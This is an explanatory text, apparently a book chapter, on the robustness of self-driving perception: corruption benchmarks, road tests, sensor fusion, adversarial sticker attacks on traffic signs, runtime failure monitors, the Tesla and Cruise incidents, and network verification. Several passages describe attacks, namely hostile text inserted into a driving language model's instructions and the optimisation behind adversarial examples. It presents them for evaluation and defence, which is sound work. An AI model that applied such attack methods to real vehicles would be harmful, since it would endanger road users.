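A corrupted input is a damaged record of an ordinary scene, such as an image partly blocked by mud on the lens or blurred by a loose mounting. Under distribution shift, the sensors may work perfectly, but the scenes differ from the training data. For example, a detector trained in a warm city may not have been trained on pedestrians in hooded winter coats. The two can overlap. Fog corrupts the image, and it is also a distribution shift if the training images contained no fog. In deliberate interference, someone makes a change intended to cause a mistake, such as putting a sticker on a sign.

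Developers can estimate how often mud or fog occurs, so a system's average performance in such conditions is informative. For deliberate interference, the worst case matters more, because an attacker looks for whichever change, such as an added sticker, does the most harm. A lens washer and new training images can reduce errors in ordinary conditions, but neither stops an attacker from trying another sticker.

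### How a corruption benchmark works

Waiting for real mud and fog is slow, so researchers usually add them to images with software. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, is the usual template. Researchers apply each corruption on a list to labelled images at several severities, run the same network on the clean and corrupted versions, and compare the scores. The labels stay valid unless the corruption hides the labelled object. Test designers usually choose the severities themselves, whereas Hu and colleagues derived their frost thresholds from experiments with people.

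In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind for models that use images and language to plan a path. They took 5,689 frames from nuScenes and applied 11 types of corruption. Six simulate sensor problems, each at three severities: darkness, excessive brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. The other five corrupt the text instructions given to the models, for example by changing letters, deleting words or adding conversation from inside the car.

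A language model sometimes produces text that the car can't convert into a path. The usual measures leave these outputs out, so a model could improve its collision rate by failing completely on the hardest frames. Liao and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

relative collision score = (collision rate with damage ÷ clean collision rate) × (1 + invalid outputs ÷ all outputs)

A score of 100% means that the damage made no difference. These are the results for darkness, including two versions of RoboDriveVLM, a model that Liao and colleagues built themselves:

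| Model | Clean collision rate | Collision rate in darkness | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.35% | 269% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.50% | 173% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 96% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.31% | 172% |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.14% | 0.25% | 172% |

UniAD, which does not use language, had its worst result under motion blur. Its collision rate rose about ninefold, from 0.13% to 1.18%, while its average path error less than doubled, from 0.66 to 1.18 metres. Reporting only path error would have greatly understated the danger.

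The relative score can also mislead. By this measure, darkness barely degrades OpenEMMA's performance and badly degrades UniAD's, but UniAD still collided less often in the dark. OpenEMMA shows little degradation because its collision rate is already high in clean conditions.

The penalty for invalid outputs is also too weak. When Liao and colleagues inserted hostile text into the instructions, the full RoboDriveVLM produced no usable path in 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its relative collision score was still 101%, almost the same as without an attack, because its collision rate in the remaining frames fell from 0.14% to 0.10%. Deleting words from the instructions caused no invalid outputs but raised the collision rate to 0.63%, so damaged text can be at least as dangerous as a damaged image.

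These tests are open-loop, and some of the models also receive the car's recent motion. OpenEMMA, for example, gets the past five seconds of speed and curvature. A planner can keep its path error low in fog by continuing the car's recent motion, as VAD largely did when Li and colleagues blanked its cameras. A steady score may mean that the model handles fog well or that it hardly used the images.

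### Whether recordings predict failures on the road

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data, first on recordings and then on a moving car. The car was a Volkswagen Passat with two separate driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that turned camera images into steering commands, and the other grouped lidar points into objects and planned a path round them.

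The researchers first used a recorded drive of about two minutes. They measured how much each kind of damage to the data changed the camera network's steering, and counted how many of the lidar system's original detections remained. They then ran the software that damaged the data on the car's own computers to see whether it could process each camera image within 33 milliseconds and each lidar scan within 200, as live data required. Finally, they altered the live data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. They started with the highest severity and reduced it when the car failed.

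The recordings were a poor guide to the road. For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failures on the road was 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that both tests put the cases in the same order and 0 means no relation. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. Some individual results pointed the wrong way:

| Damage | On recordings | On the road |
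|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression of the camera image | Mean squared steering error of 0.35 | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| Lidar points removed at random | 74% of detections survived | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Uniform noise in the lidar points | 94% of detections survived | Collided after 10% of the route |

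A worst-case measure sometimes predicted failures better than the average error did. Two changes to the image colours produced the same average steering error across severities, 0.65, but the highest error was 2.56 for the first and 1.30 for the second, and only the first made the car fail. Across all the camera tests, however, the largest single steering deviation predicted failures no better than the average error.

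The mismatch arises because each steering error on the road moves the car, so the next image comes from a slightly wrong position and may lead to a larger error. In the lidar tests, the car still detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames on the runs it completed. But it sometimes lost a vehicle for a few frames before detecting it again, which probably kept the planner from settling on a path. The average detection rate does not show these brief gaps.

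Open-loop robustness is some evidence of closed-loop safety, but not enough to approve a car. A developer who road-tested only the five camera cases that were most harmful on the recordings would have missed all five that were most harmful on the road.

Lambertenghi and colleagues had to leave simulated fog and rain out of the road tests because the camera simulations were too slow for live driving. The tests are also limited by their camera network, which follows a fairly simple design from 2016. Larger networks may fail differently.

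### Training on damaged images

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one damaged copy of each of the camera network's roughly 292,000 training images, choosing the kind and severity of damage at random, and retrained the network on both sets. They then tested the old and new versions on the street, three times each in four real conditions: mud on the windscreen, sun glare, raindrops and a wet road. The old version completed one of its 12 runs, and the new one completed all 12.

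In good conditions, both versions completed every run, and the new one stayed slightly closer to the reference path. The artificial damage helped without closely resembling real mud, which is encouraging because realistic simulation is slow and expensive.

This is a large improvement from a small experiment. Even if the new network failed on 22% of runs in the long term, it would complete 12 in a row about one time in 20. Lambertenghi and colleagues also trained and tested it on the same street, though in different seasons, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on streets it has never seen. The new network also needs roughly twice as much training data and another round of testing.

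### Street photographs and extra sensors

When mud covers a camera, better training can't recover the hidden part of the scene. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) instead gives planners old photographs of the route, so that they can draw on prior knowledge of the road. Before the drive, the system converts Google Street View images, taken about every five metres, into compact numerical descriptions. It then looks up 20 of these, covering roughly the next 100 metres, and a learned gate controls how strongly they influence the plan.

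They tested this on a difficult part of a newer version of NAVSIM by laying pictures of real lens dirt over the camera images. Heavy mud cut the original planner's score by 53.2%, from 44.9 to 21.0. With the photographs, the score fell by 32.5%, from 48.6 to 32.8. The photographs made little difference against frost, which cut the score by 22.9% without them and 21.6% with them.

The descriptions take up only 939 megabytes for about 6.5 square kilometres, and using them adds only about 9 milliseconds to each planning step. The planner can also largely ignore bad photographs. When Yeon and colleagues replaced the correct ones with images from 500 metres away, it still scored 45.3 with clean cameras, slightly above the original planner.

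However, an earlier photograph can reveal a hidden stop sign but not a child who is stepping off the kerb now. The score of 32.8 with muddy cameras is also well below the original planner's score with clean ones. NAVSIM scores only short planned paths, so the test doesn't show whether a car with muddy cameras could finish a journey.

Extra sensors supply current information, but they cost money, need calibration and add data to process. Liao and colleagues found that lidar and radar reduced RoboDriveVLM's average path error in fog from 0.62 to 0.41 metres. Lidar provides its own light, so they left its data undamaged in the darkness test, but the full model's collision rate still rose from 0.14% to 0.25%. A working sensor helps only if the software gives its data enough weight when another sensor is impaired.

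Combining data from several sensors is called fusion, and Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, designed a version that estimates where each sensor is unreliable. Their network assigns a value V to each part of the camera image and of the lidar map, with higher values for less reliable parts. It then multiplies the information from that part by a weight:

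weight = e^(−ηV)

Here η is a positive number that the network learns. If mud splashes the left of the lens, the network can therefore give less weight to the left of the image and leave the weight of the rest almost unchanged. Another weight sets how much the network relies on the camera as a whole relative to the lidar. Tao and colleagues trained the network to recognise damage by adding it artificially, so they knew exactly where it was.

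They tested the design in closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for collisions and other violations:

| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, an established fusion network | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
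| Tao and colleagues' design | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With fixed equal weights, adding a healthy sensor brought no visible benefit, because the software averaged good information with bad. The small differences between the first two rows are within the variation between runs. Tao and colleagues' design did much better, but the evidence comes only from simulation. When damage destroyed a sensor's whole signal, the network could no longer identify which parts were reliable. It also barely responded to a shift in the camera's colours.

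Liao and colleagues also adapted their model to the damage by adjusting it on 32 unlabelled samples before the test. This reduced its collision rate in darkness from 0.25% to 0.19%. But if a network changes after its developers have tested it, it is unclear how far their results still apply.

### When sensors fail together

The usual argument for several sensors is that they are unlikely to fail at the same moment. If a camera and a lidar each miss one stopped car in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same car only once in 10,000 approaches.

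Now suppose that all the misses happen in heavy snow, which accounts for 2% of driving, and that each sensor misses half the cars in those conditions. Each still misses one in 100 overall. But even if their misses are independent within the snow, both miss the same car in 2% × ½ × ½ of approaches, or one in 200. This is 50 times the combined miss rate first calculated, and testing each sensor's overall miss rate separately would not reveal the difference.

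Fog is a likely cause of such joint failures. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' simplified model, the chance that the lidar still records a point at distance d is e^(−αd), where a larger α means thicker fog. If α is 0.02 per metre, the lidar records 37% of points at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. It therefore loses distant objects in the same fog that hides them from the camera. Road spray can cover both sensors, and a faulty power supply can disable both. Even with perfect hardware, failures may not be independent, because annotators may have left wheelchair users out of the training labels for every sensor.

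In Tao and colleagues' simulations, each fusion system scored lowest when both sensors were damaged. A developer who cites redundancy as evidence of safety should therefore measure joint failures directly, in the weather most likely to cause them.

### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example in its classic form, an attacker searches for the most harmful change to an input within a size limit:

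maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, x is the original image, y is the correct answer, δ is the change to the image, ε is the maximum size of that change, and the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. This is worst-case robustness again, where the set of conditions contains every change no larger than ε. Training uses calculus to find how to change the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, and an attacker with a copy of the network can use the same mathematics to find how to change the image to increase it. The altered image may look identical to a person but still mislead the network, because thousands of tiny changes can add up inside it.

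A verifier can sometimes prove that no change within ε alters the network's prediction for a particular image. Such a proof gives little protection against a sticker, which changes a small area of the image a great deal.

Physical attacks are also harder because a printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. An attacker without a copy of the carmaker's network has to design the pattern using a different network and hope that it also works on the carmaker's.

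### Stickers on stop signs

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a real stop sign could fool a research network, and the altered sign became a standard illustration of how fragile machine vision is. They did not test the sign on a commercial car, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

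Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a much broader test on four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one from Eykholt's group, and designed a version of each on each of two research networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at about 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

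In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign never caused a recognition error. In the other two, which involved the same car, it prevented the car from detecting the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar research networks.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the way cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign and forgot it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If there are n such moments, the attack succeeds at each with probability p, and the moments are independent, then:

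chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 65% of the time. Memory therefore makes the car less vulnerable to hiding attacks but more vulnerable to fake signs.

However, memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the car on which the two attacks worked remembered signs, while the car without this memory resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' networks probably matter too, but carmakers keep those secret. The experiment covered driver-assistance features that display signs to a person. It did not test robotaxis, fake signs or bad weather.

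The rest of the driving system can also weaken an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns in the CARLA simulator to attack three complete driving systems, with full knowledge of each one's vision network. Some patterns made the network steer wrongly, but the steering controller or a rule based on satellite positioning sometimes overrode it. Patterns that made the car stop worked on more of the systems. An unexpected stop is less dangerous than a swerve on most streets, though not on a motorway.

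*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites mixed evidence. In one earlier study, attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system. In another, a pattern on the road surface could make a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have time to react. The early sticker results therefore show a weakness in the networks, but they greatly overstate how easily someone could fool an arbitrary car. A low average success rate is still little reassurance to a carmaker, because an attacker needs only one model that always misses the sign.

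### Finding the conditions nobody has tested

A robustness score applies only to the tested conditions, so developers also need a way to identify untested ones. Situation coverage divides the possible conditions into a grid and records which cells the tests cover.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a grid for camera faults, with the causes sorted into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. Engineers give each cause a few possible states, such as no scratch, a light scratch or a heavy scratch, then list the combinations and remove those that make no sense. Six causes in the use group give 144 combinations, of which 108 remain. Each remaining combination becomes part of a requirement, for example that the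 car must detect pedestrians near a crossing 50 metres ahead when its camera lens is lightly scratched.

The grids for the five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Testing each group separately therefore takes 252 tests, which is manageable. Combining every row with every row of the other groups would produce about 80 million cases, so a company has to decide which combinations matter, such as an ageing lens in low light. No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and a grid can't cover a cause that nobody listed. The current list leaves out ghost images from reflections, for example.

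Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, deals with the shortage of testing time by ranking conditions by risk. Engineers define "slices" of the data, such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles, and give each slice a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability

Severity is the harm a miss could cause, exposure is how often the condition occurs, and overreliance is the danger that good average results make people trust the detector too much. Detectability is how easily the detector handles the condition, and harder conditions get more weight. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and the engineers examine the highest-scoring images first.

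Hüger tried this on a small pedestrian detector and 1,000 street images, with time to examine 200 of them. The detector missed a pedestrian under a risky condition in 34.0% of the images selected at random and 98.5% of those selected by risk.

Much of this gap comes from how Hüger counted misses. A miss counted only if the image belonged to a risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none, so a random selection could be expected to score no more than about 37%. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random selection, so almost any image with people in it would have revealed a failure. The experiment shows that the method finds the conditions it targets, but not that a good detector would fail in them.

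The coverage figures are more useful than the headline result. Night had the second-highest weight of the six slices, yet only two of the 1,000 images showed it. Three images showed glare, and none of them made the final selection. Ranking cannot make up for images the company never collected, and Hüger wants developers to report such gaps alongside the score.

A similar table for Lambertenghi and colleagues' retrained car would have entries for mud, glare, raindrops and a wet road, all on one street at 20 km/h. The rows for real fog and snow, junctions and pedestrian crossings would be blank. A company that cited the 12 successful runs as evidence of robustness would have to show those blanks too.

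## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and stopping safely

A company's driverless cars will eventually meet conditions it didn't test. A car then has to detect the problem, limit what it does and, if that isn't enough, bring itself to a minimal risk condition. In light fog it might only slow down. If mud covers its front camera at a junction, it might drive clear and park. Stopping in its lane is usually a last resort, because another driver may hit the car or it may block an ambulance.

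In the University of York's *Robust and resilient. Designing safe automated driving systems* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch recommends several layers of monitoring, including a "self-awareness" layer that checks the system against high-level safety rules and the assumptions of its ODD. A component that makes these checks during driving is called a runtime monitor. Such monitoring is assurance in the AI safety sense, but the monitor also needs assurance in the engineers' sense.

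### Confidence and calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence value to each object, so the obvious monitor raises an alarm when confidence is low. This works only if the values mean what they appear to mean. The usual standard is calibration, which CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”* explains with an example: when a model reports 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. In symbols:

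P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

A detector that reports 1,000 pedestrians, each at 90% confidence, is calibrated at that level if 900 of them are pedestrians. If only 700 are, the detector is overconfident, and a planner that allows for 100 false detections receives 300 of them.

A detector can be calibrated overall and still be dangerously overconfident in one condition. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 detections, and is correct in 855 of the 900 made in clear weather but only 45 of the 100 made in fog. Its overall accuracy is 90%, as reported, but its accuracy in fog is only 45%. CSET therefore also wants models to express uncertainty correctly under distribution shift, but finds no method that does so reliably. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to produce a range of answers with a guaranteed success rate, depends on assumptions that are unlikely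 to hold in the real world. Bayesian methods, which use probability theory to represent a model's uncertainty, are difficult to apply to most large networks.

A more basic problem for driving is that a missed pedestrian may have no confidence value at all. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested confidence as a warning of missed objects, using a lidar detector on the nuScenes recordings. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, on a scale where 1 means a monitor ranks every bad frame above every good one and 0.5 means it ranks them at random. It probably did worse than random because the detector misses objects mostly in crowded frames, which usually also contain at least one object that it detects with high confidence.

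### Other warning signs

Developers can also train several copies of a network from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Xiong, Liu and colleagues tested this with five copies of a planner in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Each copy checked whether its planned path would overlap the predicted position of another road user, and the copies then voted. For the planner UniAD, the vote scored an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a single copy's check. For VAD, it scored 0.70, slightly worse than the single check's 0.72. That is little benefit for five times the computing, and copies trained on the same labels will probably fail in the same situations.

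A monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. It can store the network's internal representation of each training frame and compare new frames with the nearest stored ones. Yatbaz and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.617 with this method. Czarnecki and Salay describe another method, in which a network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar.

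But an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily a dangerous one. A detector may correctly identify a bright pink lorry unlike anything in its training data, and then miss a pedestrian behind an ordinary parked van. Xiong and colleagues therefore judge monitors by whether they detect failures rather than novelty.

A car can check its predictions about other road users a moment later, which gives it a signal of unfamiliar conditions that perception does not. If it predicted that a cyclist would continue straight and she turned, it can measure the error without labels. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes monitoring the sequence of these errors for a lasting change.

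Sensors can contradict each other too. If the lidar detects something solid 40 metres ahead and the camera detector detects nothing there, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. If heavy snow makes both miss the same car, there is no conflict to detect.

The simplest signal is a measured limit from the ODD, such as visibility. The car should be able to stop within the distance it can see:

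vt + v² / 2b ≤ visible distance

Here v is speed, t is the response time and b is the braking rate. With a response time of 1 second and braking of 4 m/s², a car with 60 metres of visibility may travel at up to about 66 km/h. If visibility falls to 30 metres, the limit is 43 km/h. The car can slow down gradually as fog thickens and leave the road only when the permitted speed becomes too low for the traffic around it. Visible distance is hard to measure, because a camera image with nothing in it beyond 30 metres might show fog or an empty road at night.

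### Misses and false alarms on driving data

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor, TRIM, summarises activity inside the detector over several frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Using several frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. *SAFe* (2026) marks the pixels of a camera image that belong to unknown kinds of object. RiskMonitor-G, from Xiong and colleagues, predicts whether a planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user, which they count as a collision.

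| Monitor and test | Failures or objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM, sensitive setting | 5% of bad frames | 75.9% of good frames |
| TRIM, less sensitive setting | 50% of bad frames | 23.9% of good frames |
| RiskMonitor-G with UniAD | 50% of colliding plans | About 2.6% of safe plans |
| *SAFe*, small obstacles on the road | 5% of unknown pixels | 0.04% of ordinary pixels |
| *SAFe*, PANIC benchmark | 5% of unknown pixels | 23.4% of ordinary pixels |

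The 2.6% follows from the published precision and collision rate. Even at its less sensitive setting, TRIM would produce about 1,200 false alarms over the roughly 50 minutes of test recordings, or one every two and a half seconds. Many of the missed objects were probably harmless, since TRIM has to flag any miss in the corridor, however distant. Yatbaz and colleagues offer it as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

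*SAFe* looks far better on small obstacles, but its false-alarm rate of 0.04% is per pixel. In an image of two million pixels, that is 800 pixels, enough to form a false object 28 pixels square. Its results also depend heavily on the benchmark, as do those of PixOOD, an earlier method with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on small road obstacles and 54.3% on a companion test with larger objects anywhere in the scene. Simpler scores do worse still. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) found that standard confidence and distance measures scored below 15 out of 100 on two road benchmarks.

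Monitors can also fail in the conditions where they are needed. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared a person detector's internal data with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejected images where the two diverged. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. On drawings, paintings, bad-weather photographs and other unusual images, it found on average only 34.2% of the people in accepted images. On the bad-weather photographs, which are more relevant to driving than paintings are, the figure was 71.4%, still lower than on ordinary photographs. The figures for accepted images also leave out the people in rejected images, whom a car still has to avoid.

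It is hard to show in a simulator that a system will reliably detect unfamiliar conditions on real streets. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote a full safety case for a simulated emergency-braking system that relies partly on detecting unfamiliar inputs. One of their lessons was that simulated data are especially poor at representing things other than pedestrians. Real streets contain many more such things, and any of them could cause a false alarm.

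### An hour of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would be an enormous improvement on TRIM. For a car that processes ten frames a second, it gives:

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

A car that pulled over at every false alarm would do so every 100 seconds. To make no more than one needless stop in 100 hours, it would need a false alarm rate of one in 3.6 million frames. Real failures are rare. If one happens every ten hours, the car produces about 360 false alarms for each real failure, and anyone who has to respond to the alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

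Developers can require three alarms in a row. This would cut false alarms to about one in 28,000 hours if frames were independent, but they aren't, because a puddle that causes a false alarm in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. The car also may not have time to wait for three alarms. In Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses, the vehicle has only about half a second between losing track of the stopped car and being unable to avoid it.

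*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that lets users choose a minimum average time between false alarms. The method is designed to detect a real change as quickly as that limit allows. Stricter control of false alarms generally means slower detection.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when collisions are more common. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, when RiskMonitor-G caught half of UniAD's collisions, 63% of its alarms were correct on real recordings and 95% were correct in simulated emergencies. The false-alarm rate works out almost the same in both tests, at just under 3%. The share of correct alarms differed because about 8% of the recorded samples were collisions, compared with half of the simulated ones. On ordinary roads, collisions would make up far less than 8% of samples, so most alarms would be false.

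Acting on an alarm can still reduce collisions. In the simulated emergencies, braking to a standstill when predicted risk was high cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Those scenes were designed to be dangerous, so they provide little evidence about needless braking in normal traffic.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on the driver to take over when it cannot cope, so the driver needs a warning in time to act. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the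 driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Because of gaps in Tesla's data and labelling, NHTSA also suspects there were more crashes than it knows about.

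The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA (2026), it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. On 2 July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency asked Tesla, among other things, how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after an obstruction appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

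NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. It asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a correct warning. In the letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. Drivers who believe it have little reason to watch for fog themselves.

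NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, described the investigation as still under way and reported no recall from it. So NHTSA has raised concerns but has not established a defect. The nine crashes are also a poor guide to how often the software fails, because nobody has published how many times it recognised bad visibility correctly.

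### The Cruise crash

After a car detects that something has gone wrong, it has to choose a safe response, which requires knowing what is around it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) and causing severe injuries, as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived.

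Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. After hitting her, it classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind this decision. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and was wrong about the robotaxi's position.

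Pulling over after a scrape along the side is reasonable because it clears the lane for other traffic, but it is dangerous when somebody is under the car. The car had to choose between pulling over and staying put after its perception had already failed. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. In the notice, which NHTSA quotes, the company acknowledged that its cars might try to pull over when they should remain stationary, including after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in front of them.

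Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, by Cruise's account, state officials said the company had not disclosed that the car had dragged her. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from the published investigation but had only a redacted version of Exponent's report, so outsiders can't fully check how the three errors combined.

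A simpler rule would have been to stay still after any collision until a person had checked. The car would still have to detect that it had hit something, but it would not have to work out what or where. The rule would leave some cars blocking a lane after a trivial bump, and on a motorway it could expose passengers to a second crash. On city streets, the benefits probably outweigh these drawbacks.

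### Help from a remote assistant

The person who checks can work remotely. SAE International's taxonomy distinguishes remote assistance, in which somebody elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, from remote driving, in which they steer and brake it. A remote assistant can resolve questions that need judgement more than speed, such as whether a lorry ahead is queuing or parked, or whether a worker's gesture means "go".

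Assistance is too slow for most emergencies. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 139 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer. It therefore has to slow down or stop by itself before it can use the advice, and it must be able to do so even if the mobile connection fails.

The assistant can also be wrong, as Waymo's was about the school bus in Austin. An assistant usually depends on the car's cameras, which may be muddy and may not show the area beneath the bumper. The car's software also has to request help, and it may not do so if it has classified a collision as a side impact with high confidence, unless its developers require a request after every collision.

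False alarms limit how many cars one remote assistant can help. If each car sends 36 needless requests an hour and each request takes 20 seconds to answer, the assistant spends 12 minutes an hour on each car and can handle at most five cars. If each car sends only one request an hour, the same assistant could in theory handle 180, but a power cut that disabled a city's traffic lights might make all of the cars request help at once.

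## Verification: checking a learned function against a stated property

Verification is used to find failures before release, or to prove that a certain kind cannot happen, whereas monitors and remote assistants deal with failures while a car is driving. Formal verification, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The verifier returns "yes" if the system has the property in every situation that the environment model allows. Otherwise it returns "no", usually with a counterexample, a specific situation that leads to a violation. Many tools for neural networks can also return "unknown" when they run out of time or their method is too coarse.

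Suppose engineers want to prove that a car stays in its lane. The system model contains the steering network and the car's motion, the environment model allows bends with a radius of 50 metres or more, and the property is that no wheel crosses a line. If the verifier proves this property, the proof does not cover a bend with a radius of 30 metres. The proof assumes that the car's computer runs the same network as the model and that the verifier has no bugs. It also does not show that staying in the lane is the right thing to do, since the car can satisfy the property and still hit a child standing in the lane.

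### Bounding a small network by hand

One property that engineers can state exactly is that small changes to an image must not change the network's answer. This is called local robustness:

Fᵢ(x′) > Fⱼ(x′), for every j ≠ i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an image that the network puts in category i, Fᵢ is the network's score for that category, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. Even if each number can only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has about 10³⁸⁷⁰ permitted versions. Testing them all is impossible, and an attacker's failure to find a harmful version does not prove that none exists.

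A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. It uses ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂), c = ReLU(−x₂)

output = a + b − c

The output is always the larger of the two inputs. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, each can change by up to 0.1, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.62.

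The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Since x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3. So a is at most 0.3, b is at most 0.5, c is zero, and the output is at most 0.8. This limit is too high because a can reach 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.3, while b can reach 0.5 only when x₂ is 0.5.

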